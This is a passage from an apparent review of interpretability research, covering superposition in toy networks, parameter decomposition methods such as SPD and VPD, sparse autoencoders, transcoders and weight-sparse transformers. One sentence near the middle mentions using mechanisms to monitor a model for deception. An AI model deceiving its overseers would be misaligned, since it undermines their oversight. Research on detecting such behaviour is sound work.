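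L3D can therefore separate circuits that overlap in the weights. But the network with ten inputs is linear apart from its final ReLU, so this test doesn't cover networks that compute more nonlinear functions than they have neurons. The compressed computation network was supposed to cover that case.

### Why the fifty neurons did better than expected

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation for that network's low error. The residual stream doesn't carry the inputs perfectly. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.03, so reading back one input also picks up about 3% of any other input that is present. To reach its target, the MLP has to cancel these errors as well as compute the ReLUs. Its actual task is

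y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M contains the corrections.

The network was trained to minimize mean squared error. The obvious solution, computing 50 functions and ignoring the rest, gives an error of 0.083 per function, and the trained network reached about 0.06. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, this advantage disappeared. When they made M larger, the error fell almost in proportion, up to a point. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the error immediately rose to at least that of the obvious solution. The advantage therefore depended on M still being present, and not just on M helping training find a good way to compute the ReLUs.

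The extra noise, M, can make the task easier by making some directions matter less than others. When a single input is present and positive, the ReLU has no effect, and the target is (I + M)x. With 50 neurons, the MLP's output can vary in only 50 independent directions, so it has to neglect the other 50. If M is zero, every direction matters equally, and neglecting half of them leaves half the squared error. The M used here scales the directions by factors from about 0.3 to 1.5, so the network can keep the 50 strongest and neglect the rest. For an idealised network that does this for positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, the error is about 0.065, close to the trained network's 0.06.

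This also explains why the network seemed to handle all 100 functions. The strongest directions mix many inputs, so keeping them gives every function a partly correct output. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' directions lie mostly in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors with M's 50 largest eigenvalues, though they haven't fully worked out the network's algorithm.

SPD's decomposition fits this account quite well. A network that writes 100 inputs into 50 neurons and reads them out through one shared map should have 100 components in its first matrix and one large component in its second. The decomposition may therefore be correct, but it doesn't show that SPD can separate 100 functions computed in superposition.

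### A dense circuit for every AND

A month after Bhagat and colleagues first posted their results, Newgas trained a network on the task for which Hänni and colleagues had designed their sparse construction (*Compressed Computation*, 2025). The network received 100 features, exactly three of them present at a time, and had to compute the AND of every pair. It had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, followed by a trained linear readout. The loss was root mean squared error, reweighted to give equal total weight to pairs with neither, one or both features present. Training also penalized large weights through weight decay.

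Training produced a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output. Each neuron's input weights take only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern in which features get which value. For any pair of features, there are therefore four kinds of neuron, one for each combination of weights. The table shows their outputs for a bias of 0.05, ignoring any other features that are present.

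| Weights for the two features | Neither present | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive (A) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| First positive, second negative (B) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| First negative, second positive (C) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both negative (D) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A − B − C + D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly the AND of the two features. A third feature adds noise to all four kinds of neuron, but the readout averages over many neurons of each kind, so most of the noise cancels. The same neurons work for every pair of features, but which neurons belong to each kind depends on the pair. Newgas found this circuit even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

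Newgas argues that the dense circuit is also more accurate. When s of m features are present and there are d neurons, the noise variance in each output is of order s²/d in the dense circuit and s/(√d log²m) in the sparse construction. The dense circuit should therefore be better if s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. Weight decay also favours the dense circuit, because spreading a computation over many small weights lowers the penalty.

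But the experiment is too small to test that comparison. With m = 100 features and d = 1,000 neurons, √d/log²m is about 1.5, which is less than the three features present, so we can't tell from the formulas which circuit is better at this size. The theoretical construction wouldn't be sparse here either, because it connects each neuron to a fraction log²m/√d of the features, or about 67%.

It is also unclear how much of the circuit had to be learned. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared, and the two-valued weights lowered the error only by a constant factor. Shi and colleagues also point out that decoding a function from a small trained model doesn't establish that later layers use it.

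Newgas concludes that dense circuits are a problem for methods that look for a small subset of connections inside a larger network. They are less of a problem for parameter decomposition, because a component can include every neuron. Each column of this network's first matrix multiplies one feature, and only three features are present in an input, so the input needs only three of the 100 columns. Mechanisms can therefore be sparse, at least in the first matrix, even when circuits are dense across neurons.

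### Penalising large errors more heavily

The compressed computation network was trained on squared error, and a linear example shows why that matters. Suppose a network without ReLUs has to pass 100 inputs through 50 neurons, and only one input is present, with a value of 1. The network can copy half of the inputs perfectly and ignore the others, or it can copy all 100 at half strength, which causes interference of about 0.05 in each of the other 99 outputs.

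| Solution | Average sum of squared errors | Average sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 50 inputs, ignore 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy all 100 at half strength | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.063 |

Squared error favours neither solution, but the fourth power of the error strongly favours sharing the neurons, because it penalises one large error far more than many small ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, made this change to the compressed computation network. They removed the residual connection, so that the mixing matrix could have no effect, and trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with two inputs present on average. Heimersheim had also worked on APD and on the paper that disputed the original network.

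The network learned half the functions and ignored the rest when trained with squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. Its loss was then about 28 times lower than that of the solution that ignores half the functions. Every exponent tested above two, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly over the functions.

They could also explain most of how the network works. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron turns on for 10 to 12 inputs. The output matrix recovers each function from roughly the same neurons. To test this, they moved the neuron values produced by one input to another input's neurons. For every pair of inputs with sets of equal size, the largest output was then the second input's. So an input's identity depends much more on which neurons are on than on their exact values.

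Given the sets, three numbers describe the network well: one input weight for neurons in the set, one for neurons outside it, and an overall scale for the output matrix. A network built this way has a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's. Sets the researchers designed work equally well, as long as they overlap little. The researchers can't yet fully explain why the trained network's individual weights vary around those values.

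This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the solution resembles the random sparse connections that Hänni and colleagues proposed. The match is inexact because their theory concerns features that are either present or absent, while this network computes ReLUs of continuous values.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, by a separate group, reports the same dependence on the loss. The group trained 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons and calculated the least interference that any linear readout of each network's features would have. This was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum for a network of that size when the loss was squared error, and almost exactly the minimum when the loss was the fourth power of the error.

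A random arrangement of features also comes very close to the minimum, so the second number is not very impressive. A stricter measure is how many features can be present before some feature can no longer be read reliably. On this measure, the fourth-power networks beat untrained ones by 42% at the smallest width but only 18% at the largest.

### What one computing layer can't test

The networks of Newgas and of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have only one computing layer, so they have no propagation error, which is the noise that idle circuits output from the second layer on. Without this error, nothing in the network requires a circuit to use only a small share of the neurons, so a dense circuit in a one-layer network doesn't contradict the prediction that each circuit uses only a small share.

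The one-layer networks in the unfinished experiment described earlier also used few neurons per circuit only after the researcher added noise to the inputs. But noise can't be the only cause, because in the network trained on the fourth power, each input uses about 11% of the neurons without any added noise. Newgas's network differs from that one in task, loss and weight decay, so we can't tell which of these made its circuit dense. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition still arises in networks with several computing layers, and whether such networks would learn anything like the correction layers that Hänni and colleagues designed.

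It is also hard to predict from these results what language models do. Their usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct next token, not a squared error or a fourth power. This loss is very large for a confident mistake, which might favour sharing neurons, as the fourth power does, but none of these experiments tested that.

The early toy networks are more limited tests of decomposition methods than they first seemed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to try APD and SPD on their network, where the methods would have to separate functions that actually share neurons. Even there, knowing the algorithm doesn't fully determine the right decomposition. When one input is present, about six neurons are on, so dividing the output matrix by neuron gives about six pieces in use. Dividing it by function gives only one, provided the decomposition doesn't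 have to reproduce the small interference in the other 99 outputs. Researchers would have to decide how much of that interference matters before they could say which decomposition a method should find.

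## Where the two criteria give different decompositions

In most of the toy networks, searching for sparse features and searching for sparse mechanisms should yield much the same parts. The results differ most clearly in Braun and colleagues' thought experiment, where a layer applies the same linear map to every input.

### One linear map, many latents

Suppose the layer computes y = Mx, where M is a rotation, and some of the inputs are about cats. All the cat inputs share a direction c, and they differ in three smaller details:

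x = c ± 0.3e₁ ± 0.2e₂ ± 0.1e₃

The four directions are perpendicular and have length one. The sign of e₁ might record whether the cat is sitting or standing, and the other two signs record finer details. This gives eight kinds of cat input, which we assume are equally common.

A transcoder with a single cat latent can read c and write Mc, but it misses all three details. If it has two cat latents, one for sitting cats and one for standing cats, it gets the largest detail right. The table shows further splits, with a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1.

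| Cat latents | Active per cat input | Squared error | Strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.11 |

Every split lowers the loss. A dictionary could instead have one latent for cats and a pair of latents for each detail. This would match how we built the data, but it needs four active latents per input, and its loss is 0.16. None of these numbers depend on M, so the latents reflect the variety of the inputs rather than anything the layer does to them.

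The layer does the same thing to every input, so the best decomposition that sums to M is a single component of rank d. In SPD and VPD, this component would appear as d rank-one pieces that the network needs together on nearly every input, as happened when SPD was applied to the identity matrix. If we count only active parts, the transcoder looks far sparser, because it has one active part where SPD and VPD have d. Counting the bits in both lists can reverse the comparison, as in the earlier rotation example.

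### Switching the other pieces back on

We could try to copy the transcoder's solution in the weights. For each of the eight kinds of cat input xᵢ, take the rank-one piece

Pᵢ = M xᵢxᵢᵀ / ‖xᵢ‖²

Each piece alone gives exactly the right output on its own input, as each of the circle's 36 pieces did in the earlier example.

The problem again comes from switching the other pieces back on. With all eight on, the output along Mc is seven times too large, while the sitting-or-standing detail shrinks from 0.30 to 0.19 and the smallest detail nearly disappears. The output is then much too long and points almost exactly at the average cat. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same argument to explain why VPD shouldn't split features.

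A leftover component can make the sum correct again, but it has to contribute about −6 along Mc. With random masks, the output is right on average but is typically off by about 1.9, while the correct output has length 1.07. Training can avoid these errors by marking most of the pieces as needed, but that removes the benefit of narrow pieces.

### What happens to spare capacity

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD avoids splitting on their language model. Their main decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents. They trained versions with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times that capacity, up to about 156,000. They then counted the subcomponents in use, meaning those active at least once per million tokens.

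All four versions used between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By comparison, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them at both sizes.

The result is more impressive because VPD's frequency penalty favours replacing a common subcomponent with several rarer ones. The larger versions also had room for these narrower pieces, so training would likely have produced them if they had been an easy way to lower the loss.

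The published figures cover only one language model, with four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues say they saw the same pattern in every other model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks and a two-layer model trained on simple stories. The number of subcomponents in use also depends on the cutoff. Elsewhere they report 9,972 for the main decomposition, counting those with an average causal importance above one in a million.

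The meaning of the transcoders' growth is less clear. A larger dictionary might be splitting old features or finding real ones that the smaller dictionary had no room for. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* works out when each should happen. If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and the best use of an extra latent is to represent the next most common feature. The dictionary then finds as many features as it has latents, without splitting any.

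Curved features change this, because covering the same curve with more latents can keep lowering the loss. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found by N latents grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

In one simulation, a single very common curved feature took up most of the dictionary, and 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. But on artificial curves and surfaces whose points also varied in distance from the origin, adding latents soon stopped improving the trained autoencoders. The researchers don't know which case real networks resemble.

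### Checking the splits geometrically

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the parts found at different sizes. They counted two parts as a match if their output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. If one latent in a small dictionary matches several in a large one, the large dictionary has probably split it. In the 4,000-latent per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the latents in use had more than one match in the 32,000-latent version. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest. Cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results.

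The first figure is good evidence that the transcoders were splitting latents. The second is weaker evidence that VPD wasn't, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and VPD decompositions don't match one another very well. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from a different random starting point, the average similarity between a subcomponent's output vector and its best match was 0.48, just below the cutoff. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, scored between 0.61 and 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored no higher than VPD.

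Some of this variation would be harmless, because a component of rank d can be divided into rank-one pieces in many ways and two runs may divide it differently. If that were the only difference, grouping the pieces into components should make the runs match, but the grouped components had an average similarity of only 0.32. At least for this model, the number of parts is much more reproducible than the parts themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

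### Latents with gaps

Splitting can also remove the general latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent then represents punctuation in general, although that may be the category the model uses.

In a related failure, called absorption, the general latent remains but stops responding to some of the inputs it should cover. Sharkey gave an example in a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. A small dictionary might have a latent for words beginning with "e", while a larger one might have a latent for "elephant" and another for every other word beginning with "e". The sparsity penalty favours this for the same reason it favoured separate latents for birds and for all other animals.

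*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", even real ones, so splitting is not evidence that a network lacks them. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), studies of toy models generally find that ordinary dictionaries recover the true features under favourable conditions, but split or absorb them when some features are special cases of others.

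It is harder to say how common absorption is in real models. Shi and colleagues point out that published rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and come without an estimate of false positives. They also describe a complementary error in dictionaries that are too narrow, so keeping the dictionary small isn't a safe way to avoid the problem.

The requirement that unneeded parts can be switched back on should rule out absorption in a parameter decomposition. If the "elephant" piece contained its own copy of the general "e" mechanism, the general piece would have to count as unneeded on that word. Switching it back on would then add the same contribution a second time. The capacity experiment doesn't test this directly, since it only counts the parts in use.

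### Connections between latents

To explain a computation, researchers also need to know how the latents of one layer affect those of the next. Braun and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't make the connections between latents in different layers sparse, even if few latents are active in each layer.

The linear layer shows how quickly the connections multiply. Suppose it has 512 dimensions, with a dictionary of 16,384 latents before it and another after it. If latent j in the first dictionary has direction dⱼ, and latent i in the second has an encoder that reads along eᵢ, the connection between them is

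eᵢᵀMdⱼ

Most of these numbers are small but not zero, because the directions can't all be perpendicular. There are about 268 million connections, but M has only 262,144 entries. Doubling the size of both dictionaries would quadruple the number of connections without changing what the layer does.

On any one input, only the connections between active latents matter. If 20 latents are active on each side, there are 400 such connections, which a person could sort by size. But another input may use a different 400, and a person couldn't tell from the list of connections that one rotation produced them all.

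Splitting also makes it harder to measure what a single latent does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) runs each latent's direction through the model's weights to see whether the latent has a specialised role. If several latents represent a concept together, each carries only part of the effect and may fail the test. The paper suggests this is one reason relatively few latents passed in Llama 3.1 8B.

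Parameter decomposition doesn't guarantee sparse interactions either. VPD limits how many subcomponents an input needs, but those subcomponents can still affect one another through every neuron they share. Bushnaq and colleagues have some preliminary evidence that these interactions are simpler than the worst case. They speculate that VPD's training may discourage subcomponents with many strong interactions, because these would be hard to remove independently.

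### Where the latents point

A list of latents also leaves out why their directions are arranged as they are. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* proposes testing whether we understand an activation space by asking whether someone could build an equivalent one from our explanation. If we told them only what each latent means and when it is active, they might choose nearly perpendicular directions at random. The resulting space would contain the same features but be less useful to the model.

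Language models place the days of the week around a circle in the right order. Superposition alone doesn't explain this, because directions would then overlap only for lack of space, and the overlaps would have no meaning. An explanation could include the exact directions, but they would be a large matrix of numbers that we don't understand. A commenter thought the post conceded too much by allowing the explanation to include correlations between features, because a full set of correlations already contains most of the interesting structure.

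The days may be arranged in a circle because this allows a simpler mechanism. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, one rotation of about 51 degrees turns each day into the next, and this rotation has rank two. If the days had seven independent directions, the same operation would have rank seven. A list of seven latents doesn't show that the circular arrangement makes the operation simpler.

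Braun and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a latent that represents Einstein. Its direction is close to those of latents for physics, Germany and famous people. They propose that it points partly in the physics direction because the network applies physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction.

This is still a hypothesis. In the interview with Filan, Sharkey said that testing it would take either a convincing toy model of feature geometry or a method that works on larger networks. He also conceded that the approach might only move the problem from features to parameter components, which could have an unexplained geometry of their own.

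### Defining features through mechanisms

Braun and colleagues also use mechanisms to define features. They object to each of the three definitions that Elhage and colleagues had considered:

- If any function of the input can be a feature, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat".
- If features must be interpretable, the definition excludes concepts that people don't yet have.
- If a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, the definition explains one network by referring to another, which is somewhat circular.

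Another proposal is that a feature is a property of the input that activates particular mechanisms. A network with separate mechanisms for cats and cars then has a "cat" feature and a "car" feature. It has a "cat or car" feature only if it has a mechanism for that combination.

This definition avoids that circularity because faithfulness, minimality and simplicity refer to weights, inputs and outputs. We can therefore look for mechanisms without first deciding what the features are. But the features then depend on every choice that affects the mechanisms, including the data and the penalties.

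Whether a network has a "cat or car" feature also depends on these choices. Suppose the network has one rank-one piece for cats, uv₁ᵀ, and another for cars, uv₂ᵀ. Both write to the same direction u, so their sum, u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, also has rank one, like the groups of eight circuits in the earlier example. If cats and cars never appear together, APD's description length slightly favours merging the two pieces into a single "cat or car" piece, while VPD's frequency penalty favours keeping them separate. We could defend the merged version because this part of the network sends later layers the same signal for cats as for cars.

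The definition also works poorly for mechanisms that are always active. The linear map responds to every input, so the property that activates it is just being an input. Sharkey accepts that some components are easier to understand as steps in an algorithm than as features. The definition has a similar problem with continuous quantities. If we know that the next-day rotation is active, we know that the network is using it, but not which day it started from. That depends on where the activation lies on the circle.

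### The case for dictionaries

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, host Nathan Labenz told Sharkey that he thought of feature splitting as a good thing. As a dictionary grows, a latent for vanilla might split into latents for French vanilla and ordinary vanilla, which sounds like finer resolution. Sharkey replied that researchers waste effort if they explain distinctions the network doesn't use, such as those between cats in different positions. He allowed that the latents might match the network's own variables at some dictionary size. But at that size, some groups of latents might already be too fine while others needed further splitting, and he saw no obvious way to tell.

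Our linear layer treats sitting and standing cats alike, but it passes the difference on, and a later layer might use it. The eight narrow latents are a poor description of what this layer does, but they correctly capture the information that passes through it. A decomposition of the weights would contain the same always-active component for every text, so we couldn't learn anything about cats from it. We need features to describe what a network represents at a given point.

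Dictionaries may also be most useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues that makes this case in its title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives a more technical defence, arguing that a dictionary that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry, even if that geometry is spread over many latents. The paper attributes many of the known failures to reading latents one at a time. For example, two dictionaries trained from different starting points may cover the same curve in different, equally valid ways. Changing a single latent may also push the activation off the curve, whereas moving between the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday changed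 the model's predictions smoothly.

The paper recovers whole curves by grouping latents that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. This worked on artificial data and found both known and new structures in a language model. But many latents respond to a mixture of things, so the researchers consider the method unreliable, though the best currently available. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead changes the dictionary itself, building the hierarchy into the design so that general and specific latents don't have to compete.

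Sharkey thinks mechanisms may be better even for monitoring a model. A model might use the same mechanism for deception in many situations where its activations point in different directions, so a dictionary could miss what those situations have in common. Nobody has yet found such a mechanism by decomposing a model's weights. Sharkey also said that "none of these decompositions are right", referring to both approaches, since each divides something continuous into separate parts.

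Researchers could test whether a network uses a particular distinction without fully decomposing the network. They could change only the sitting-or-standing part of an activation and see whether the output changes, much as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count. If the output changes, the finer latents represent something the network uses, although the test doesn't identify the mechanism that uses it.

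## Methods that make computation sparse without decomposing the weights

Researchers can also build this kind of test into the training of a dictionary, so that training does little to favor distinctions the network doesn't use. Other methods sparsify the connections between latents, the maps that carry one layer's activation to the next, or the weights of a newly trained network. Most of these methods come from researchers who had previously worked on sparse dictionaries.

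### Keeping the latents that affect the output

An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce an activation, including any parts of it that later layers ignore. In May 2024, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the target. They put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activation, ran the remaining layers, and trained the autoencoder on

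L = KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here y is the model's original prediction for the next token, and ŷ is its prediction with the reconstruction inserted. The KL divergence measures how much the two predictions differ. The model's own weights stay fixed. Two of the researchers, Braun and Sharkey, later developed APD.

The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The last column is the increase in the model's prediction loss from its normal value of 3.139.

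| What the dictionary has to match | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the activations of later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same loss, the ordinary dictionary uses 2.5 times as many latents per token as the one trained only on the output. Much of what the ordinary dictionary describes therefore seems to have little effect on the prediction. The end-to-end latents are also less clustered in activation space, which suggests less feature splitting. Automated scoring rated them at least as interpretable as the ordinary latents when training also required the activations of later layers to match.

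The third dictionary is meant to address a drawback of training only on the output. With that training, the activations in later layers ended up far from their original values, so the model may have been computing the same prediction in a different way. Two dictionaries trained only on the output from different random starting points also had quite different latents, whereas the other two kinds of dictionary were reproducible.

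The same training target may partly explain why VPD gives different parts on different runs. If so, matching some hidden activations, as APD did in a few experiments, might reduce the variation.

End-to-end training selects latents by their effect, but it doesn't explain how the model computes them or what later layers do with them.

### Fewer connections between latents

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, address the connections directly. They train one autoencoder on the input x of an MLP and another on its output y. For each pair of latents, the derivative Jᵢⱼ gives the change in output latent i for a small change in input latent j. The matrix of these derivatives is the Jacobian, and the method penalises its entries:

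L = ‖x − x′‖² + ‖y − y′‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

Both autoencoders keep only the k strongest latents on each token, so they need no penalty on the strengths. Keeping so few latents also makes the calculation feasible. Two dictionaries of 32,000 latents have about a billion possible connections, but with k = 32 at most 1,024 can be non-zero on any one token. Training the pair takes about as long as training two ordinary autoencoders.

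On Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries while barely affecting reconstruction or interpretability scores. A stronger penalty reduced quality, almost entirely in the output dictionary.

The derivative predicts the effect of large changes well here, although it describes small changes, which was a weakness of APD's attributions. When Farnik and colleagues lowered input latents by 1, a large change given their median strength of 2.5, the derivative predicted the effect almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs of input and output latents. Most of the exceptions were close to a threshold, where lowering the input latent switched the output latent off. The test changed one latent at a time within one MLP, so it doesn't cover attention or removing many latents together.

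*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* also reports sparser Jacobians in trained models than in copies with random weights, and takes this as a sign that the method finds structure the model has learned. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that this comparison counts entries above a fixed size. If training only scaled down the MLP's output, every entry would shrink and the Jacobian would look sparser, although the computation would be the same. Farnik agreed that more data on this comparison would help. The comparison with ordinary autoencoders is better supported because the researchers checked that the largest entries kept roughly their size while the rest shrank.

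Sparse connections don't prevent feature splitting. In the earlier example of a linear layer with 400 connections between active latents, the penalty could leave about 20 strong ones if each output latent points along the rotated direction of one input latent. Those 20 are much easier to read for a single input, but describing the layer across all inputs would still take a list of 16,384 pairs instead of one rotation.

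Splitting features into more specific ones can make the connections denser. In *Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders*, Drori trained dictionaries for all six layers of Pythia-70m together with a mask that fixes which latents may influence which. The mask is the same for every input, and the dictionary had no general "animal" latent, so a later latent that depended on whether the text mentioned an animal might have to connect to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and many other latents. In the run that Drori examined most closely, latents had about 100 connections each, and Drori expected obvious gains in interpretability only below about 20. Many latents also never became active, so the experiment isn't strong evidence for or against the approach.

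A replacement with few connections may also follow different steps from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known Boolean circuit, where cross-layer transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step computations that gives the same behaviour.

### A few linear maps for each input

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, July 2025) describes how transcoders, which Anthropic's interpretability team had relied on heavily, "shatter" a computation into tiny pieces. For example, transcoders represented addition as a lookup table, with separate latents for facts such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them.

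Their alternative, which they abbreviate to MOLT, imitates an MLP with a sum of gated linear maps:

MLP(x) ≈ Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The gate φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) is zero for most maps on most inputs. When it is nonzero, the map UₜVₜ transforms the whole activation, whereas a transcoder latent can only add a multiple of one fixed direction. The maps have ranks from 32 to 512, with more maps at the lower ranks. The sparsity penalty multiplies each gate by the Frobenius norm of its map.

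On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error for a given number of active parts than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Those transcoders had about 10 million latents and, by the team's scaling rule, 32 times as many parameters as the MOLTs.

Counting active parts favours the MOLT, though, because its parts are larger. Under APD's coding scheme with α = 8, a map of rank 32 takes at least 256 bits, while identifying and describing one of 10 million latents takes about 31. The difference in parameter count is better evidence that the MOLT is a compact description, because it includes the size of every map.

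Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the input affect the replacement's output in the same way as the MLP's. A transcoder with 50 active latents can change its output in at most 50 directions, which limits how well it can match the MLP. In an 18-layer model, MOLTs matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, and larger transcoders matched it less well than smaller ones.

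It is easier to see when a map is active than what it does. One is active on full stops and another on Spanish text, but the pairs of latents that each map connects most strongly were hard to interpret. Some maps also seem redundant, such as a "France" map that carries a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

A MOLT can represent the rotation layer correctly with a single map whose gate is always open, but its penalty wouldn't necessarily lead to that solution. A rotation in 512 dimensions has size √512, or about 22.6. A rank-one map that handles only one kind of cat input has size 1, and its gate can keep it off for other inputs. With enough maps, splitting the rotation this way would again lower the penalty. VPD's masks would rule this out by switching the other pieces back on, but MOLT training never reopens closed gates to test the result.

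### Training with few non-zero weights

Another option is to train a network that is easier to take apart from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code with the usual prediction loss. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also limited activations to about one non-zero value in four.

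In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains the appeal of weights that are exactly zero. Jacobian autoencoders are also meant to produce few connections between features, but a zero weight guarantees that there is no connection, not even a weak one due to interference.

To measure the result, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well, holding every neuron and channel outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits found in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

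One of them closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and nine weights. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in the complete sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than the small size of the circuit.

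These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will never be as efficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge.

To study existing models, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. This is a promising early result, but it covers only two hand-picked signals. It shows that the models share information at those points, but not that they compute it in the same way.

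### Are the small circuits real?

Drori reproduced the main result on a different dataset in February 2026, then examined the circuits more closely in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The search for a small circuit chooses which nodes to remove, and that choice can itself account for some of the circuit's accuracy. To test this, Drori made up a task in which the correct next word is "is" if the sentence is about a man and "when" if it is about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, even though no model would have learned such a rule. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", required about 10 nodes.

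In another task, the model had to pick the pronoun that matched the first of two names. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so the circuits that failed did not capture how it solved the task.

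Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made the problem worse. Drori notes that the results are evidence against the search procedure, not against training with sparse weights. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen searches in that field exploit cancelling effects in a similar way, and recommended VPD's remedy, which is to choose removals randomly or adversarially.

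In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half of the text.

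| Model | Non-zero weights with a rule that holds up on new text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

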